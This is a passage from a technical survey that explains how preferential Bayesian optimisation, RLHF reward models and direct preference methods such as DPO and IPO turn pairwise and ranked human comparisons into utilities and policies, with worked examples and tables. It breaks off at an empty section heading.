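With Gumbel noise, Luce's formula gives the probability of a choice, and Astudillo and colleagues used it for queries of up to six options. Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, considered people who pick their k favourites from each query, and introduced multinomial predictive entropy search for this setting. If the person ranks the top k, the probability under the Plackett-Luce model is the product of the first k factors of the formula for a full ranking. For four options with strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probability of naming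 the first option and then the second is 4/8 × 2/4 = 1/4. If the person names these two without ranking them, the probability of the opposite order, 2/8 × 4/6 = 1/6, is added, for a total of 5/12.

Studies differ on how much larger queries help, probably partly because they measured progress differently. Siivola and colleagues found no clear difference between batches of two to six options, but they measured progress against the number of options evaluated, so a batch of four counted as twice as much as a pair. Astudillo and colleagues measured it against the number of queries and found much faster progress with queries of four than with queries of two, and a smaller, less consistent gain from four to six. Larger queries therefore look more attractive when the person can answer only a few queries than when each option is expensive to produce.

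The definition of qEUBO also suggests diminishing returns from adding options. For unrelated options whose utilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected utility of the best is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.27 with six.

Full rankings added little in Siivola and colleagues' tests. With batches of four, the choice of acquisition function mattered more than whether people ranked the whole batch or only picked a winner. On data about people's preferences for sushi and sweets, every method only just beat random search. Siivola and colleagues blame noise and suggest that random search with large batches may be a good choice when answers are very noisy.

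### Bounds on regret

Theoretical work usually measures cumulative regret, which counts the quality of every option shown, not only the final recommendation. Kayal and colleagues define an option's regret as the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half, and a comparison's regret as the average of its two options' regrets. If the best option would beat the two options 75% and 65% of the time, the comparison's regret is 0.2.

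Three results from 2024 and 2025 bound the total regret after T comparisons under the logistic link. They assume a known kernel that describes how smooth the utility function is. The bounds depend on the maximum information gain, Γ, which measures how much T comparisons can reveal about this function. For very smooth functions, Γ grows only as a power of ln T. For the rougher functions described by the Matérn family of kernels, it grows as T^(d/(2ν + d)), where d is the number of inputs and a larger ν means a smoother function. The last three columns of the table give the resulting power of T for ν = 2.5. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

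| Result | Bound | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (2024) | (ΓT)^(3/4) | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024) | κ²Γ√T | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| Kayal and colleagues (2025) | √(ΓT) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Total regret cannot exceed T/2, so a bound with T raised to a power of 1 or more gives no information. If the power is below 1, the average regret per comparison falls towards zero.

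Xu and colleagues' algorithm compares one option from the previous query with the option that has the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating it. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) say in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that this algorithm does not work with comparisons alone, because choosing its settings requires direct measurements of the utility. Pásztor and colleagues treat the choice of a pair as a game in which the first option is chosen to raise a cautious estimate of its probability of winning, and the second is chosen to lower that estimate.

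Kayal and colleagues divide the search into rounds of increasing length. With a budget of 10,000 comparisons, the first four rounds have 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625, and the last has the remaining 112. In each round, the algorithm repeatedly selects the pair whose gap is most uncertain. After each round, it fits the model to that round's answers and removes every option that very probably loses to another remaining option more than half the time.

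The factor κ² disappears because of the first round. If that round is long enough, with high probability all the surviving options beat one another between 25% and 75% of the time. The slope of the logistic link is p(1 − p), so its reciprocal is at most 1/(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 5.3 for these pairs. In later rounds, 6 can therefore replace κ in the proof, where κ was about 22,000 in the earlier example. The first round contains only about √T comparisons, so it adds at most about √T/2 to the regret even if all its options are terrible.

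The rounds also remove a factor of √Γ. The uncertainty measure depends on which pairs the algorithm has asked about but not on the answers, so the questions in a round are independent of the answers in that round. This independence allows narrower confidence intervals.

However, κ still affects how long the first round has to be. The bound holds only when T exceeds a threshold, which grows roughly as κ⁴ under the condition in the proof. For κ = 22,000, the threshold is more than 10¹⁹ comparisons, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a search with a few hundred questions.

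The experiments are more encouraging about practical use. Kayal and colleagues compared their algorithm with that of Pásztor and colleagues on artificial functions and on ratings of 275 restaurants from Yelp, a review website. Over 60 runs, the algorithm from Kayal and colleagues had lower average regret in every test. Its regret was high during the early rounds and dropped sharply whenever a round ended and it removed poor options.

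### Are comparisons as good as numbers?

Kayal and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of numerical measurements needed. For Matérn kernels, their algorithm needs about 1/ε^(2 + d/ν) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find an option that the best one would beat with probability at most 1/2 + ε. Scarlett and colleagues had earlier shown that no algorithm using numerical measurements can improve on this exponent.

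This is plausible because a comparison of two similar options loses surprisingly little information, even though it reveals only the sign of the difference between their noisy scores. For evenly matched options, the sign retains 75% (logistic noise) or 64% (normal noise) of the Fisher information in the full difference about the gap between their true scores. The loss becomes severe only when one option is much better, and the elimination rounds avoid such pairs.

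The numbers can still differ when they are of "the same order", because the result ignores constant factors, and each comparison requires two options instead of one. The result also assumes the form of the noise in advance, so it can't show whether people give more reliable comparisons than ratings. The match with the lower bound is not a complete proof, because Scarlett and colleagues assumed normal noise, while the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise. Kayal and colleagues describe the comparison with the bound as an informal justification.

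### Local search in many dimensions

All the methods so far search the whole space of options, which becomes difficult when there are many inputs. A region half as wide as the full space in every direction covers a quarter of it with two inputs, but less than a millionth with 20. Earlier methods for such problems assumed that only a few directions matter. Menn and colleagues instead adapted three local methods from ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which improve a good option step by step:

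- TuRPBO searches only within a small region around a central point, and adjusts the size of the region as it goes.
- GIPBO asks questions that reduce the uncertainty about the slope of the utility function at the current point. It then takes a step of fixed length in the direction of the estimated slope.
- PrefSQP estimates both the slope and the curvature from randomly chosen points nearby, then searches along the direction they suggest.

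GIPBO and PrefSQP use the fact that a Gaussian process's derivatives are jointly normal with its values, so comparisons provide information about slopes as well as utilities. With numerical measurements, the uncertainty that remains after a measurement depends only on where it was made. With comparisons and the Laplace approximation, it also depends on which option wins, because a surprising answer adds more curvature than an expected one. GIPBO therefore calculates the remaining uncertainty for each possible answer and averages the two results, weighted by the answers' probabilities.

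Menn and colleagues tested the three methods on random functions, standard test functions and the tuning of simulated controllers. The local methods often had much lower cumulative regret than global ones when there were many inputs and the best options occupied a narrow peak, particularly if the search started in a good region. Global methods remained competitive on smoother problems with fewer inputs. Low cumulative regret matters most when trying a poor option has real consequences, as when an engineer tunes a machine by running it.

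## The reward model in RLHF, 2017 to 2023

Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for a single option for one problem, such as choosing the settings of a machine. A reward model for a language model has to score any response to any prompt, including the many responses, most of the total, that nobody has compared. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta trained such models with the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce likelihoods and changed the details of the loss.

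### Rewards summed over a clip

Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The agent acts at every time step, so the reward model gives each step its own reward, and the utility of a clip is the sum of these rewards. If the sums are R_1 and R_2, then

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(R_1 − R_2).

One comparison shows only which clip probably has the larger total reward. Researchers need comparisons of many overlapping clips to work out which moments earned that reward. People could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a win for each. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

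The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that human raters have a constant chance of making an error, even when one clip is obviously better. Half of the random answers favour each clip, so with a gap d the probability becomes

0.9σ(d) + 0.05.

This probability always lies between 5% and 95%, so the loss from any single answer is at most −ln 0.05, or about 3. The table shows the loss and its gradient when a person prefers the clip with the lower score.

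| Gap | Loss, plain | Gradient, plain | Loss, with 10% random answers | Gradient, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.85 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 0.98 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 2.99 | 0.001 |

With the allowance, the gradient peaks at 0.63, at a gap of about 1.5, and then falls towards zero as the gap widens, because under the model a very surprising answer is probably a careless one. This limits the effect of a mistaken click on a correct score, but it also slows the correction of a score that is badly wrong. If the reward model scores a bad clip 6 units above a good one, each correct answer has a gradient of only 0.04.

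The allowance for random answers also increases the estimated reward gaps. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the gap is 1.10 under the plain model and 1.25 under the model with the allowance. At 90%, the gaps are 2.20 and 2.83. At 95% or more, no finite gap maximises the likelihood under the model with the allowance. The main language-model papers that followed left the allowance out of their losses.

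### From four continuations to two summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers read a prompt and picked the best of four continuations. Showing four at once spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. The loss is minus the logarithm of Luce's formula. If the labeller picks response b, it is

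−ln[exp(r_b)/(exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))].

A small training step raises the chosen response's score in proportion to 1 − P(b) and lowers each other response's score in proportion to that response's probability. If all four scores start equal, these factors are 0.75 for the chosen response and 0.25 for each of the others.

The answers were noisy. On two tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time when judging how positive a text was and 46% when judging summaries of Reddit posts.

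Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices to train a model to continue text in a desired style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. For summaries, they used 60,000 choices, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the text. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suggest that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. A reward model fitted to those labellers' choices will reward copying along with everything else they favour.

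Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to pairs. They also trained the labellers more closely, and the labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. If r_w is the score of the preferred summary and r_l that of the other, the loss is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l).

This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood for one comparison, and the difference in scores is the log odds that a labeller prefers the first summary. The researchers released about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback over human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

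### One comparison, from label to gradient

A reward model usually starts as a language model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The language model's last layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that outputs a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes this as the standard design.

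Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. The first rises with how directly a response answers the question, and the second rises with its length. (A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, and few have such a simple meaning.) Response A has the hidden state (2, 0), response B has (1, 1), and the current weights are (0.5, 1). A labeller prefers A.

1. The scores are 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 1.0 for A and 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5 for B.
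2. The model gives the labeller's answer a probability of σ(1.0 − 1.5) = 0.38.
3. The loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97.
4. The derivative of the loss is −0.62 for A's score and +0.62 for B's, since σ(0.5) = 0.62.
5. The derivative for the weights is −0.62 times the difference between the hidden states, (1, −1). A step of size 0.1 against this derivative changes the weights to (0.56, 0.94).

The new scores are 1.12 and 1.50, and the probability of the labeller's answer rises to 0.41. The new weights apply to every prompt, so a single answer has slightly raised the value of directness and lowered the value of length everywhere. The kernel in a Gaussian process spreads information between similar options in the same way. Actual training also backpropagates the derivative through the rest of the network, which changes the hidden states.

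### Rankings split into pairs

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine, and applied the pairwise loss to each pair instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula for rankings.

Shuffling these pairs into one data set caused the reward model to overfit after a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model would be trained on the same text in eight separate updates. The researchers instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. The network then processes each response once and uses the nine scores for all 36 pairs. This took much less computation, and the model predicted new comparisons better. Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight, however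 many responses the labeller ranked.

Pairs from one ranking contain less information than the same number of independent comparisons. If the responses are equally good and the pairwise method is used, the 6 pairs from a ranking of four give as much information about the scores as 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine give as much as about 11. Ranking nine responses still saves labour if it takes less time than 11 independent comparisons.

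Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied the training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. The limit can be estimated by assuming that two labellers answer independently, with the same probabilities. If every pair of responses has a favourite that labellers choose with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so p is about 0.84 and a perfect reward model would be right about 84% of the time. If labellers instead always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, a perfect model would be right only 72.6% of the time. The actual limit lies between these two values.

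### Margins for strong preferences

A pairwise label doesn't record whether the preference was strong. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in which labellers also said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The researchers used these ratings to set a margin m in the loss:

−ln σ(r_w − r_l − m).

With no margin, a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 3 has a gradient of only 0.05, so further training widens the gap only slowly. With a margin of 3, the gradient is 0.5 and the gap keeps growing. The researchers tried two sets of margins and measured how often the reward model agreed with the labellers on a helpfulness test set.

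| Labeller's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

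The margins helped a little, mostly on the clearest pairs, and the large margins slightly hurt accuracy on the closest ones.

The margins had a bigger effect on the scores. If nine labellers in ten call A significantly better than B and the tenth says the reverse, the fitted score gap is 2.2 with no margin, 3.1 with a margin of 1 and 5.1 with a margin of 3. The Llama 2 researchers saw the scores split into a high group and a low group, more sharply with the larger margins. They warned that reinforcement-learning algorithms can be sensitive to such changes and suggested future work on calibration.

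The margin also changes what the formula means. With m = 3 and two equally good responses, σ(d − m) gives each a 5% chance of winning, which leaves 90% unaccounted for. In the Rao-Kupper model, this remainder is the probability of a tie, and σ(d − m) is the chance that the noisy difference exceeds a threshold m. On this reading, a labeller chooses "significantly better" only when the perceived difference is above 3. But "better" should then mean a difference between 2 and 3, with probability σ(d − 2) − σ(d − 3), and the margin loss omits the upper limit. The margin loss is therefore a training adjustment rather than the likelihood of the four-point ratings.

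*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the margin as a common extension, and Lambert notes that methods that train the policy directly on preferences use margins heavily. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's own confidence to avoid paying people for ratings, and reports better accuracy.

### From score to policy

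The comparisons do not determine the zero point of the scores, so developers have to set it before they train the policy. Some also rescale the scores.

| Work | Zero point | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Average reward | Constant standard deviation |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Average response of the original language model | Standard deviation of 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Average human-written summary | Log odds |
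| Ouyang and colleagues | Average human-written demonstration | Log odds |
| *Llama 2* | Standardised before policy training | Standardised before policy training |

Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of human-written summaries, so a positive score means that a summary is better than that average, according to the reward model. But each prompt still has its own free constant, so a score of 1 may not mean the same thing on different prompts.

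For a prompt x and a response y, the policy's reward in most of these papers is

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the response under the policy and the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is the KL penalty. Suppose that a response scores 1.5, β is 0.2, and the policy now produces this response 20 times as often as the reference model did. The penalty is 0.2 × ln 20 = 0.60, so the reward is 0.90. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy's responses varied, and it keeps them similar to those that the reward model saw in training.

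Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then trains the policy by making responses more likely if their reward is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. It can learn the typical reward for each prompt, so the free constants do little harm.

The reward's unit matters more, because the trained policy depends on the reward divided by β. The Llama 2 researchers standardised the reward scores and set β to 0.01 for their smaller models. By the formula for the optimal policy, if one response scores one standard deviation higher than another, training should multiply the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰⁰, which would make the policy almost deterministic. Training doesn't get that far because the researchers stopped it after 200 to 400 iterations, using tests on separate prompts to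 decide when. The number of training steps and the KL penalty therefore both limit how far the policy moves.

### Trusting the estimate too much

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed this procedure mathematically in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that the hidden states are fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of their entries, so only the last layer's weights are unknown.

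Zhu and colleagues first asked whether splitting rankings into pairs makes the estimates worse. If people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, both the split-pair estimate and the estimate from the full formula converge to the true weights as the data grow, but the full estimate has a smaller error in large samples. In their simulations, the difference was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

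If all the responses are equally good and each has its own score, splitting rankings into pairs takes about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same accuracy as fitting a Plackett-Luce model to the whole rankings.

The full Plackett-Luce estimate loses its advantage if people don't rank from the top. In the earlier example, where a judge builds the ranking from the bottom, every pair still follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the split-pair estimate still converges to the right gaps, but the full estimate does not. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the full estimate puts B about 0.61 above C, when the true gap is 0.69. A developer who is unsure how labellers produce their rankings may reasonably accept the split-pair estimate's small loss of efficiency.

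For their second result, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses. In this problem, a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large the data set.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. Labellers have compared A with B thousands of times, and A is clearly better. Response C has only a 20% chance of beating A, but it has appeared in just one comparison, against A. If C wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score allowed, and the policy always picks it. C's true reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 below A's, so the average loss is 0.2 × 1.39 ≈ 0.28. Further comparisons of A with B don't reduce this loss.

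Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to judge each policy pessimistically, by its lowest expected reward within a confidence region for the weights. In the example, C's single win leaves its score so uncertain that its lower limit is far below A's, so the pessimistic policy picks A. They prove that this policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, provided that the data cover the best responses well. Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, often favours options with a high upper limit. This makes sense there because the next answer will correct a mistake, but a fixed data set provides no further answers.

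Pessimism also requires a zero point, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, which makes a lower limit on an absolute score useless. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure each response relative to a reference, and suggest the most common hidden state in the data as that reference.

The theory is a limited guide to real language models. The error bound contains the same factor for flat tails as the bounds on regret, so it becomes very loose when the rewards have a wide range. For rewards that are not a weighted sum of fixed features, one term of the bound does not vanish however much data there is. The pessimistic algorithm also can't be applied directly to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. But the penalty depends on how likely a response was under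 the reference model, not on how uncertain its score is, so it would give little protection against errors in the scores of a common type of response that labellers have rarely compared.

### The two pipelines side by side

Preferential Bayesian optimisation and the reward model of RLHF share a likelihood but differ in almost everything around it.

| | Preferential Bayesian optimisation | Reward model in RLHF |
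|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of an answer | Probit or logistic link | Logistic link, or Luce's formula |
| Utility function | Gaussian process | Neural network |
| Result of the fit | Posterior distribution | Usually one score per response |
| Comparisons | Often tens or hundreds, each chosen by the algorithm | Thousands to more than a million, mostly collected in advance |
| Use of uncertainty | Choosing the next question | Usually none |
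| Final product | One option | A policy that responds to any prompt |

Dataset size explains much of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues had about 33,000 prompts with at least four responses each, or more than 130,000 texts. An exact Gaussian process would need a covariance matrix with 17 billion entries, about 140 gigabytes, and would have to factorise it repeatedly. Approximations can reduce the memory and computation, but a Gaussian process also needs a kernel that measures how similar two texts are. A pretrained language model's representations already capture many of the relevant similarities.

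Without a prior, the score of a response that wins all its comparisons can grow without limit unless something else stops it. Lambert notes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond the standard loss. Developers often rely on brief training instead. Ziegler and colleagues and the Llama 2 researchers both went through the data once, and the Llama 2 researchers found that training for longer could lead to overfitting. Christiano and colleagues came closer to the Bayesian approach by penalising large weights, which has the same effect on the best estimate as a normal prior on the weights.

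The researchers also chose which pairs to ask people about. They trained several reward models on different random samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Like information gain, this avoids pairs for which every model predicts an even match. But the researchers called it a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They thought the ideal rule would use the expected value of the information, as the knowledge gradient does.

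Most language-model projects have updated their data in a simpler way, by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred a policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one whose comparisons all came from the original model. Fresh comparisons made no clear difference for the simpler style tasks. Meta collected new comparisons every week for Llama 2, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the policy starts to write in ways it hasn't seen. As the policy improved, labellers found it hard to choose between the responses in more and more pairs. Their choices in close pairs are harder to predict, but provide more information about the size of the gap between the two responses.

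### Judges and automatic checks

Rewards can also come from a generative judge, a language model that reads the responses and writes a verdict. The judge can explain its choice and follow new instructions without retraining, but it has to generate text each time, while a Bradley-Terry reward model produces its score in a single pass.

In 2023, the Llama 2 researchers compared their reward models with GPT-4 at choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's labellers 58.6% of the time on helpfulness and 58.1% on safety, compared with 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness reward model and 64.5% for its safety reward model. The reward models had an advantage because they were trained on the same labellers' answers, and current judges are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023. The researchers also used GPT-4 to check their own results, since a policy may learn to produce responses that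 its reward model overrates. Llama 2's chat model beat ChatGPT by a smaller margin when GPT-4 was the judge than when Meta's reward models were.

For some tasks, a program can check the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. These verifiable rewards require no labellers and no assumption about noise in human judgements. They also have a meaningful zero, because a failed test shows that the response is wrong, while a low Bradley-Terry score shows only that people would probably prefer something else. Developers still need human preferences or a judge to determine which of two correct explanations is clearer.

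## From likelihood to policy without a reward model, 2023 to 2026

The RLHF pipeline fits a reward model, then trains a policy on its scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can instead fit the Bradley-Terry likelihood directly to the policy. Their method, DPO, inverts the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to express rewards in terms of the policy. Every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, so a likelihood for rewards can be rewritten as a likelihood for policies.

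### Deriving the loss

For a prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over its own responses y, of

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

Define a policy π* by reweighting the reference model:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

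r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

If we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels and the average becomes

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π, π*),

the form of the objective that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses to introduce DPO. Only the second term depends on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy.

The formula for the reward is hard to use by itself because nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Let Δ be the log-ratio gap between the preferred response y_w and the other response y_l:

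Δ = ln[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − ln[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

The difference in reward is then βΔ, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes the DPO loss, −ln σ(βΔ).

The earlier example of three equally likely responses, with reward gaps of ln 3 and β = 1, confirms the cancellation. The optimal policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, and Z is 13/3. For A, the log ratio is ln(27/13) = 0.73, and adding ln Z = 1.47 recovers its reward of 2.20. For B, the log ratio is −0.37, and adding ln Z recovers its reward of 1.10. The log ratios differ by 1.10, as do the rewards, so Z isn't needed to compare A and B.

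Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function can be written this way, up to a constant for each prompt. Among the versions that differ only by such constants, exactly one has Z(x) = 1 for every prompt, and DPO fits that one. This sets the arbitrary zero point that reward-model developers have to set by hand.

### What training does

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other response, both with weight βσ(−βΔ). At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so Δ = 0 and the weight is β/2. When βΔ reaches 3, the weight has fallen to about 0.05β. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

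The gradient formula, which also appears in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), contains β twice. If people prefer one response 75% of the time, the fitted gap Δ is (ln 3)/β, or 1.1 for β = 1 and 11 for β = 0.1. With a smaller β, the policy must therefore change more to reach the fitted gap, but its first steps are smaller.

DPO needs no sampling from the policy during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or improved on PPO's response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. However, DPO can learn only from preferences, while policy-gradient methods can use any reward, including the results of automatic checks.

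### Rankings and the probit link

Z(x) cancels in any model where adding the same amount to every reward leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, not only in models with a logistic link. All the random utility models described so far have this property.

For the Plackett-Luce model, let s_i = β ln[π(y_i | x)/π_ref(y_i | x)]. The loss for responses ranked 1, 2, …, n is

−Σ ln[exp(s_k)/(exp(s_k) + … + exp(s_n))],

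where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. Adding β ln Z(x) to every s_i multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number. Suppose β = 1 and the policy now produces three responses 2, 1 and 0.5 times as often as the reference model did. Their strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so the ranking in that order has its earlier probability of 8/21 and a loss of 0.97.

For the Thurstone model with equal, independent noise, the pairwise loss is

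−ln Φ(βΔ).

A developer can use this loss with the same policy, data and reference model as ordinary DPO, and only the link changes.

### When the link changes the policy

Finding the single best response requires only the order of the utilities, but a policy trained with a KL penalty turns each reward gap into odds. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, β = 1, and the fit reproduces people's preferences exactly. Multiplying the probit gaps by 1.701 puts them on the logistic scale.

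| People who prefer A | Policy's odds of A, logistic link | Policy's odds of A, rescaled probit link |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.54 to 1 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 3.15 to 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 192 to 1 |

Multiplying the probit gaps by a constant has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by it. Tuning β can therefore make the two columns match at one level of preference, but not at every level. A smaller β magnifies the differences. Setting β = 0.1 raises all the odds to the tenth power, so the logistic policy's odds at 99% are about 590 times the probit policy's.

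The two links differ much less if the gap comes from a chain of close comparisons. In the earlier chain of five steps, each with a 75% preference, the policy's odds of the top response over the bottom one are 243 to 1 under the logistic link and about 310 to 1 under the rescaled probit. The choice of link matters most for pairs that people have compared directly and judged almost unanimously.

All this also applies to a policy trained with a separate reward model, since the optimal policy has the same formula. DPO makes the dependence easier to see because the link function acts directly on the policy's probabilities.

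### Near-certain preferences

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised another problem with DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first released in 2023. When the data show a unanimous preference for one response over another, the fitted reward gap is infinite, so the KL penalty loses its effect and the optimal policy never produces the losing response, whatever the value of β.

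The DPO loss for such a pair falls to 0.01 at Δ = 4.6 if β = 1, and at Δ = 46 if β = 0.1. A larger β slows the drift from the reference model but does not limit how far it can go.

Small samples make this common. If the true preference is 80%, three annotators will all choose the same response about half the time. In many preference data sets people compare each pair only once, so the observed share is always 0% or 100%. DPO's loss contains nothing to stop the probabilities from reaching zero in these cases, but in practice they don't, because a neural network can't fit every pair separately and developers can stop training early.

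Azar and colleagues think RLHF with a separate reward model is more robust because the reward model underfits. Suppose training stops when the reward gap for a unanimous pair is 3. The optimal policy with β = 1 then has odds of 20 to 1, and the KL penalty still constrains it. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds scale. Raising a preference from 50% to 75% adds ln 3 to the reward gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.66%. They define a general objective, ΨPO, which applies an increasing function Ψ to the probability that a response wins and maximises the average result minus a KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ is the log odds, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

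Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability itself. Let μ be the policy that produced the responses in the data. The optimal IPO policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × exp(its average chance of beating a response from μ/β).

A win probability can't exceed 1, so the exponent stays finite. When two responses are equally common in the data, the optimal gap is Δ = (p − 1/2)/β, where p is the share of people who prefer the first. If β is set so that a 75% preference gives odds of 3 to 1, as in the logistic column above, a 99% preference gives 8.6 to 1 and a unanimous preference gives 9 to 1.

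The loss for one comparison is

(Δ − 1/(2β))².

Each answer sets a target gap of 1/(2β) in favour of the winner, and the best fit is the average of these targets, (p − 1/2)/β. A small sample can still give IPO the wrong gap. If the true preference is 80% but all three answers agree, the fitted gap is 0.5/β instead of 0.3/β, which is two thirds too large but still finite.

IPO gives each response a single score, even though it does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. The score is the soft-Copeland score from preferential Bayesian optimisation, with opponents drawn from μ, so it depends on which responses are in the data. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. IPO favours B if all three are equally common, but A if C never appears.

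Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, removed the dependence on a fixed μ by drawing both responses from the current policy and using a trained preference model to choose between them. They prove that the optimum of this online version of IPO is a Nash equilibrium, where each of two copies of the policy does as well as it can against the other after allowing for the KL penalties. In the example, the equilibrium moves towards always choosing A as the penalty shrinks. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is still a stationary point of online DPO, so the two methods generally lead to different policies.

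### Which losses are likelihoods

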